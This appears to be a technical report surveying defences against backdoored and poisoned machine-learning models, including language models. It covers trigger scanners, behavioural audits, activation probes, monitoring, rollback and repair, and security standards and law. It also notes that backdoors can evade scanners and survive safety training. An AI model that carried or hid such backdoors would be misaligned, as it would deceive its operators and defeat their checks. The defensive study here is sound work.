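Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, never runs the suspect model. The method subtracts the original model's parameters from the fine-tuned ones and calculates how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. Raw scores are nearly useless, because two unrelated clean models fine-tuned from the same original rank the tokens in much the same order (a correlation of 0.78). The method therefore compares each score with those from about five clean fine-tuned models:

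z = (token's score − average clean score) / standard deviation of the clean scores

The token with the highest z is the suspected part of the trigger.

A behavioural audit searches for bad behaviour instead of a trigger. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) presents one for the attack in *PoisonForge*, where the task itself sets off the behaviour. The audit compares the fine-tuned model with the original model on 141 tasks and selects the three on which their predictions differ most. It then collects up to 90 answers to each of those tasks and reports any word or phrase that appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers and none of the original's.

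*TokenScanner* (2026) checks small add-ons for image generators by testing every token in the vocabulary. The table compares the results.

| Scanner | Backdoors tested | Poisoned models caught | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Fixed trigger and fixed output, 270 million to 14 billion parameters | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Fixed trigger that leads to insecure code | 5 of 6 | 0 of 13 |
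| Khilar | Fixed phrase, two models with under 500 million parameters | 14 of 14 | 0 of 6 |
| Sun and colleagues | One poisoned task, 8 billion parameters | 56 of 108 | 1 of 30 |
| *TokenScanner* | Seven attacks on image-generator add-ons | 96.6% | 11% |

The false-alarm rates are uncertain because few clean models were tested. By the reasoning used for the 3,000 tests, no alarms on 13 models is consistent with a true rate of up to 21%, and no alarms on six with a rate of up to 39%. Khilar's method also flagged two of the six before its scores were adjusted for how far training had moved each model.

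Sun and colleagues' audit named the right task in 56 of 108 attacks, but this understates its performance because many of the attacks had barely worked. Among the 53 attacks that succeeded at least 60% of the time, the audit named the right task in 45. The link between success and detection is partly a result of the method, since the researchers used 60% as the threshold for both.

An audit needs a good list of tasks. When the researchers removed the poisoned task from the list, the audit passed 100 of the 108 models as clean. When they searched all 141 tasks, instead of three, for repeated phrases, the audit flagged 21 of the 30 clean models. A narrow model needs a much shorter list, but a narrow job causes false alarms of its own. One clean model, trained to write sentences from tables, used the word "record" in almost every answer, and the audit reported the word as planted.

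### Backdoors the scanners miss

A scanner for one kind of backdoor can miss another completely. Sun and colleagues ran a released trigger scanner, apparently Bullwinkel and colleagues', on 18 of their models, and it flagged none because those models had no trigger phrase. It also failed to extract the trigger from two models that did have one and responded to it every time. Those two were trained to predict only the answers, not the prompts containing the trigger, which may be why they had not memorised it, though their training differed in other ways too.

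Triggers based on a topic are also hard to extract. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) sampled 512 texts from a model with a backdoor about Harry Potter, and only one was related to Harry Potter. That text stood out once the researchers compared the model's internal activity with that of a second model. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct triggers based on meaning, such as the year being 2028, from internal activity. Although they knew what the bad behaviour was, their methods worked only on toy backdoors.

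Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the company's scanner needs the model's files and works best when the trigger always produces the same output, and recommends using it as one layer among several. The test for insecure code also used a program that counts security flaws, so the auditor had to know what kind of harm to measure.

Attackers can adapt to scans as they do to other defences, and Khilar found that an attacker who knew the scoring method could evade it without weakening the backdoor. Khilar also summarises proofs that someone who constructs a model's parameters directly can hide a backdoor that no efficient test will find, at least in certain kinds of network. The proofs don't cover attackers who can only add training data, and according to one recent argument, a backdoor learned from data must leave traces that an auditor can learn too. A builder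 therefore has more reason to trust a scan of a model it trained itself than a scan of one it downloaded.

A scan that misses some backdoors can still be useful. Suppose one add-on in 100 has a backdoor of a kind that *TokenScanner* was tested on. At the scanner's reported error rates, only about 8% of the add-ons it flags have a backdoor. But only about 0.04% of the add-ons that pass have one, down from 1% before the scan. If clean alternatives are easy to find, a builder can discard every add-on the scanner flags.

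### Reading internal activity

If the builder already knows a backdoor's trigger, the model's internal activity can be used to detect when the trigger is active. In TrojAI, researchers recorded h, the list of numbers a language model computes at a given layer, for inputs that set off the backdoor and inputs that did not. They averaged h over each group, subtracted the second average from the first to get a direction d, and scored each new input by h · d. Across the backdoors in 40 models, the best layer's AUC averaged 0.935. Most of the signal was present by the fourth of 32 layers, so a monitor could stop the model before it wrote anything.

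The score was almost perfect (0.998) when the attacker's text came right after the trigger, but only 0.865 when it could appear anywhere later. The method also needs examples of the trigger, so it suits an operator who has found a backdoor and must keep the model running until a replacement is ready.

### Releasing the model beside the old system

The plant can first run the new model alongside its existing inspection schedule, recording predictions without acting on them. Staff then mainly review the cases where the two disagree. Running them together exposes problems that a test set can't, such as a sensor that sends its readings late.

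Parallel running gives little evidence about rare failures. In 60 days the model might make 100,000 predictions while only six machines break down. Even if it predicts all six, it could still miss up to 39% of failures. The builder can gather more evidence by testing the model on readings from past breakdowns that it did not train on. The next stage is to let the model schedule inspections for a few machines, and then for more if it performs well.

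After release, staff should inspect a random sample of the machines the model doesn't flag, as well as the ones it does. If they inspect only flagged machines, they won't learn how many faults the model misses until the faulty machines break down. If 60 random inspections of unflagged machines find no faults, staff can be about 95% confident that no more than 5% of unflagged machines have one.

### Drift alarms and logs

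A drift alarm compares live data with a reference period. A simple one converts each day's average reading into z, its distance from the normal average in standard deviations, and sounds when z exceeds 3. It is slow to notice small, lasting changes. If a loose sensor raises the average by one standard deviation, the alarm takes 44 days on average to sound. A running total is faster:

S today = the larger of 0 and (S yesterday + z − 0.5)

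Normal days pull the total back towards zero, while the loose sensor adds about 0.5 a day. An alarm set at S = 5 detects the loose sensor in about 10 days. Each sensor gives a false alarm about once in 930 days, compared with once in 740 under the simple rule. A plant that monitors 70 machines this way would still get a false alarm roughly every two weeks.

The operator should also track the model's outputs, including the share of machines it flags and how often it abstains, and compare predictions with outcomes as the outcomes become known. These averages won't reveal a backdoor that an attacker uses twice a year, so the operator also needs logs detailed enough to investigate a single failure. Each entry should hold the input, the model version, the prediction, the results of the checks, what the staff did and what they found. M3AAWG requires services to log all administrative events, and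 recommends logging every addition, change or deletion of data and sending alerts about unusual activity. It also forbids recording passwords and keys in the logs.

These records also help after an attack. NIST describes poison forensics, which traces an error seen in use back to the training examples that caused it. The builder can do this only if it still has the exact data used to train that version of the model.

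### Staged retraining and rollback

Retraining gives an attacker another chance to poison the model. NIST points out that in the known cases of Tay, Gmail's spam filter and VirusTotal, the attackers sent poisoned data after the first release, counting on continuous updates. Instead of updating continuously, a plant can freeze a batch of new records, check them, train a candidate model and run the full test plan before replacing the current model.

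The builder must test each candidate on a fixed set of old cases that never came through the retraining data. Otherwise, someone who corrupts the new records also corrupts the test. The builder should also compare each candidate with the first approved version as well as the latest. If a rule lets each version score one percentage point lower than the previous one, twelve monthly updates could lower the share of failures caught from 95% to 83%.

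Rollback means returning to an earlier version, so the builder must keep old models with their data, code and settings. M3AAWG recommends clear version numbers for model parameters and requires a hash of them. The most recent old version may also be poisoned. If a contractor began falsifying records in March and the plant retrains every month, an attack discovered in September may have affected every model since April. The February version predates the false records, but it was trained without data from the compressor that arrived in June. Until a replacement is ready, the plant would need to put that compressor back on the fixed inspection schedule.

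### Repair or retrain?

A builder who finds a backdoor can try to repair the model. Pruning removes the neurons that respond to the trigger, or that are inactive on clean inputs. Further training on clean data may weaken the backdoor. Unlearning targets it directly, for example by training the model on inputs that contain the reconstructed trigger but have correct labels.

TrojAI scored repairs by how much of the attack they removed and how much accuracy they preserved:

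fidelity = (drop in attack success / original attack success) × (accuracy after / accuracy before)

A repair that cuts attack success from 100% to 10% and accuracy from 95% to 90% scores 0.85, which is the share of attack success it removes (0.9) times the share of accuracy it keeps (0.947). In a test on image classifiers, simple pruning scored 0.52. The trigger still worked 24% of the time, and accuracy on clean images was 71%. Models that had no backdoor were only 51% accurate after pruning, so pruning as a precaution can do more harm than the attack it guards against.

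A better method used a second network to correct the model's internal activity without changing its parameters. It cut attack success to 7% and kept accuracy at 96%. But the second network was trained on 288 similar classifiers, half of them with known backdoors, and an ordinary builder doesn't have such a collection.

SEAM, another method from the programme, first trains the model on clean inputs with random labels until it forgets its task and the backdoor, then retrains it on the task with a small set of correct examples. Reese and colleagues report that SEAM outperformed earlier repairs on images and text. They still call complete removal an unsolved problem, because nobody can be sure that a repaired model is clean.

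It is hard to know which part of a model to repair. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found that, in backdoors that switch a model's language, the internal features that best detect the trigger don't necessarily control the behaviour, although removing certain other features did suppress it. When Khilar restored the original values of all the parameters that had revealed the trigger, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time.

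Repairs can also be too narrow. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the original trigger could set off the same behaviour, so tests of a repaired model have to include variants of the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite work by Hubinger and colleagues in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors, and training against adversarial inputs made the backdoors harder to detect.

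Retraining from a trusted snapshot avoids these doubts, as long as the snapshot predates the attack. The builder returns to data and parameters from before the first suspicious record, adds later records that have passed fresh checks, and trains again. For a small maintenance model this may take minutes or hours, so repair is useful mainly as a stopgap. For a fine-tuned language model, the builder can restart from the original download and repeat only the fine-tuning. If the download already contained the backdoor, the builder has to start from a different model. Repair makes most sense when no clean snapshot exists or when the original training was too expensive to repeat.

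## What do standards and laws ask of developers?

Governments and standards bodies now ask for many of the practices described so far, including provenance records, input checks and monitoring. Most of their documents are voluntary. The main binding one is the European Union's AI Act, whose requirements on robustness and security do not apply to anyone until December 2027. The documents mostly leave developers to decide how well each practice has to work.

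### NIST's draft controls

NIST keeps a general catalogue of security controls for information systems, and an overlay adapts some of them to a particular use. The January 2026 outline is for an overlay on using and fine-tuning predictive AI, and its two cases are the maintenance and recruitment models.

NIST explains 11 controls in the outline and lists 48 more by name only. The controls most relevant to bad data are all among the 48: provenance, input validation, predictable behaviour when an input is invalid, restriction of inputs to trusted sources and approved formats, and fail-safe procedures. A builder can learn from the outline that NIST proposes a provenance control, but not what a provenance record for a vibration log should contain.

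The 11 explained controls are more practical. NIST suggests giving each training pipeline and monitoring program its own identity, with access only to the datasets it needs. It wants organisations to scan for vulnerabilities at deployment and after any significant change to the model or its data pipeline. It also expects them not to deploy a model that fails to meet their quality metrics, which can include resilience to known attacks. Each organisation chooses its own metrics and pass marks.

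NIST selects controls by matching them to the attacks in its taxonomy, which does not cover accidental failures. Input validation and fail-safe procedures would still help if a sensor were replaced, but a method that starts from attacks could easily overlook other accidents.

NIST planned to publish a full draft for comment by the third quarter of the 2026 fiscal year (April to June 2026). Its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still listed only the outline when NIST updated it on 20 October 2026. Under an executive order, US agencies must write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", so the new name does not mean the subject has changed. NIST aims to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources. It does not require organisations to use the overlays.

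### ETSI's baseline standard

The European standards organisation ETSI has gone further by finishing a standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), also known as EN 304 223. The standard is voluntary and builds partly on a British government code of practice.

ETSI assigns duties by role. A developer creates or adapts a model, including by fine-tuning. A system operator runs it, and a data custodian controls who may use the data and keeps it intact. A plant that trains a maintenance model on its own records and then runs it has all three roles. ETSI uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations.

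| Subject | Requirement | Who must meet it | Related recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and inputs | Check and clean them, and do so again when user feedback or continuous learning changes the model | Developers, operators and data custodians | Document the sources of training data, including fine-tuning data and feedback |
| Public training data | Document its origin, how the developer obtained it and how the model uses it | Developers | Record the web address and time of collection |
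| Unexpected inputs | Design the system to withstand them, along with attacks and system failures | Developers and operators | None specific to such inputs |
| Testing | Test models before release, and again before deployment | Developers before release, operators before deployment | Use independent security testers |
| Models from elsewhere | Repeat the evaluations before using a released model | Developers and operators | None specific to the repeated evaluations |
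| Monitoring | Log system and user actions | Operators | Analyse the logs for drift, poisoning and other unexpected behaviour |

As the monitoring row shows, ETSI requires operators to keep logs but only recommends that they analyse them. A plant could therefore meet the requirement without anyone reading its logs. Similarly, ETSI requires operators to have a recovery plan but only recommends making sure that they can restore a known good state.

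The provision on unexpected inputs is broad enough to cover both a crafted vibration signal and a sensor that reports in the wrong units. But "withstand" is hard to test, because a system that abstained on every reading would be useless but would never act on a bad one. A companion document on assessing conformity might make the provision more precise, but *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, from the British trade association techUK, described it as still in development after the standard came out.

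### Government guidance on data

*AI Data Security* (2025), the NSA's joint guidance cited earlier on drift, covers data in more detail than ETSI or NIST. It recommends a signed database that lets users add entries but not rewrite its history. Anyone who changes a record should sign the new version. If the database fails its certificate check before a training run, the builder should abort the run and audit the data.

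For data bought or downloaded from others, the NSA and its partners recommend asking the supplier to certify that it contains no known compromised material. They advise organisations that lack the resources to check web-crawled data not to use it until there are better ways to establish trust. They also admit they cannot yet prescribe precise methods for filtering such data, and call the filtering a "best-effort endeavor".

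The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) and seven partner agencies, including the NSA, published guidance on the AI supply chain five months later. It covers downloaded models and outside services as well as data. The agencies advise organisations to hold external data on isolated systems, scan it there, and move it to internal systems only after it passes. They also advise keeping a register of approved model versions and testing each new version before adding it.

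The Australian guidance states the limits of these measures more openly. It says a matching hash shows only that a file is the one the source published, so it gives no protection if someone poisoned the data before publication. It also warns that comparing a model with historical data is worthless if that data is poisoned too, and that it can be hard to verify that security tools work. It is less careful about how common attacks are, since it says that attackers are already poisoning training data and that several organisations have been victims, but names no incident.

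Both sets of guidance are voluntary. In *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), CISA only encourages government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review the NSA document.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets its strictest requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 15 requires these systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it.

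The article treats accidents and attacks separately. Its fourth paragraph requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its surroundings. The suggested methods include backup systems and fail-safe plans. If a system keeps learning in use, its developers must also limit the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later training. The maintenance model could have a similar feedback problem when repairs prompted by its alarms change the records it later learns from.

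The fifth paragraph covers attacks, including poisoned training data, poisoned pretrained components and adversarial examples. Providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to them "where appropriate". *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) makes a similar distinction, associating non-adversarial robustness mainly with shifts in the data.

It is unclear whether the article fully covers insiders. It requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties", and a contractor whose job is to write repair records may be neither unauthorised nor a third party. But the same paragraph also lists data poisoning without limiting who the attacker can be, so a regulator could still decide that insiders are covered.

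### Which models does it cover, and when?

The recruitment model is the easier case. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists recruitment among the uses that the Act treats as high-risk under Annex III.

Whether the maintenance model is high-risk depends on what happens when it fails. It may be high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product or of critical infrastructure. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrowed the definition of a safety component. Systems used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, service efficiency or quality control no longer count, but systems whose failure would endanger health and safety do. A model that schedules pump overhauls to save money would probably fall outside the rules. It might fall inside them if the pump cools a chemical reactor and the staff rely on the model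 to warn them.

The same regulation postponed the requirements. Those for Annex III systems, such as recruitment tools, will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. Those for AI in products under EU safety laws, such as medical devices, will now apply from 2 August 2028. Both dates are fixed, so the requirements will apply even if the supporting standards are late.

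Systems already in use get an exemption. If a private employer puts a résumé screener into service in November 2027, Article 15 will apply to it only if the design later changes significantly. Providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

### The missing standards

The AI Act relies on technical standards to turn phrases such as "appropriate level" into requirements a developer can check. A company that follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has officially listed for the purpose, is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law. According to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), the first such standard for the AI Act, EN 18286, covers quality management under Article 17. The Commission announced it on 19 October 2026, as reported in Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. Following that standard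 does not give a company an official test of whether its model resists poisoning.

A standard for the cybersecurity part of Article 15 exists only as a draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), which the European standards bodies sent to their members in May 2026. *Artificial intelligence*, the project page of the German standards body DIN, describes the draft as providing "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves a security goal. The other documents lack such criteria, although these could still be procedures to follow rather than numbers to reach.

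The July regulation also added another route to compliance to the AI Act, through the Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 EU law on the security of digital products. If a high-risk system falls under the Cyber Resilience Act and meets certain conditions in it, regulators will treat the system as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. The first standard supporting the Cyber Resilience Act came out on 18 November, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. This route does not cover accuracy or resilience to accidental faults, so a builder would still have to deal with the replaced sensor.

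### Machinery as a sector case

Some products follow the rules of their own sector. The July regulation removed machinery from the products to which the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply directly. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that this moves the protection into machinery law rather than abolishing it. The Commission must add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the EU's machinery regulation. These must reflect the AI Act's requirements, including Article 15, and are due to apply by 2 August 2028.

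If a manufacturer builds a failure-prediction model into an industrial press as a safety component, the press would have to meet the new machinery requirements, while a classifier in a medical device would remain directly under Article 15. The Commission must specify by August 2027 where existing product laws, such as those on medical devices, already give enough protection to replace parts of the AI Act. Machinery manufacturers may rely on the standards written for the AI Act until machinery has its own AI standards, so the missing standards affect them too.

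### How the documents compare

| Document | Binding or voluntary | Does it cover accidental inputs? | Does it set a measurable threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's outline | Voluntary and unfinished | Partly, through input validation and fail-safe controls listed by name | No, each organisation sets its own |
| ETSI's standard | Voluntary | Yes, under "unexpected inputs" | No |
| NSA's guidance | Voluntary | Yes, mainly as data drift | For encryption, but not for model behaviour |
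| Australian guidance | Voluntary | Partly, through data quality checks and tests for drift | No |
| Article 15 | Binding on high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes, as errors, faults and inconsistencies | No, but the provider must declare the system's accuracy |
| EU machinery rules for AI | Binding by August 2028 | They should, since they must reflect Article 15 | Not yet written |

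The NSA and its partners can name a specific encryption method, AES-256, because cryptographers agree on how to judge such methods. Researchers have not yet agreed on how to judge filters for poisoned data, whose results depend heavily on the attack.

There are also good reasons not to set one threshold for every model. A missed pump failure and an unfair rejection do different kinds of harm, and a fixed test would encourage builders to design for that test. But without any threshold, two companies can claim to follow the same provision and get very different results. In Ayad's simulated factory, one novelty check caught almost no unfamiliar faults and another caught all of them, though either would count as an input check.

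### Demands that fit the evidence

The documents' requests for provenance and hashes are well founded. A hash check at download would stop the attack that Carlini and colleagues demonstrated, which replaces images through expired domains. The NSA guidance tells users to discard whatever fails the check, but does not mention that this can remove much of an older dataset.

Spammers and others have attacked systems that learn from users, which also supports ETSI's requirement to repeat data checks when feedback changes a model. The NSA guidance similarly calls for cleaning the data before every training run.

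The advice to combine several models is well supported if each model learns from different records, because partition voting can then guarantee that a few bad records won't change a prediction. The NSA guidance recommends "multiple, distinct" models but doesn't specify separate data. Ten different models trained on the same poisoned log could all learn the same error. The Australian guidance is closer to the evidence because it specifies different datasets or subsets. It also notes that the method may cost too much for low-risk uses.

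### Demands that promise too much

The NSA guidance recommends adding clean data to "outnumber" a small number of poisoned examples, so that the model "forgets" them. This can work when the clean examples contradict the poisoned ones. It is poor advice against a backdoor, because Souly et al. and Clarke et al. found that unrelated clean data barely weakens a backdoor and can even strengthen it.

Augmentation, which the guidance suggests as a way to get more data, has another problem. It means making slightly altered copies of existing examples, and those can include poisoned ones. If a log of 1,000 records contains 20 false ones, making ten versions of every record gives 10,000 records with 200 false ones. The false share is still 2%, and the attacker now has ten times as many examples. Augmentation can lower that share only if the builder copies records already known to be clean.

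Meeting testing requirements can also make a model seem safer than it is. ETSI requires builders to rerun evaluations on a downloaded model, which may reveal general damage or a false claim about its accuracy. But Gu and colleagues' backdoored traffic-sign detector would probably have passed an ordinary evaluation. Article 15's accuracy requirement has the same weakness. Providers must declare accuracy but not the success rate of attacks, so a provider could truthfully declare high accuracy for a model with a working backdoor.

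Supplier certificates are weak evidence for a similar reason. A supplier that has never found poison in its data can honestly certify that the data contains no known poison, but the best filters in some experiments missed nearly all the poison. The certificate is more useful for assigning responsibility afterwards, particularly if the contract requires the supplier to report any poison it discovers later.

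The Australian guidance overstates the benefits of two defences. It suggests that adversarial training can improve a model's overall performance, but the image classifiers that Bunzel compared lost accuracy on ordinary images. It also calls pruning and fine-tuning effective ways to reduce the risk of malicious changes, though it acknowledges that they often make a model perform worse. In the TrojAI results, simple pruning badly damaged clean models, which is a reason not to prune every downloaded model as a precaution.
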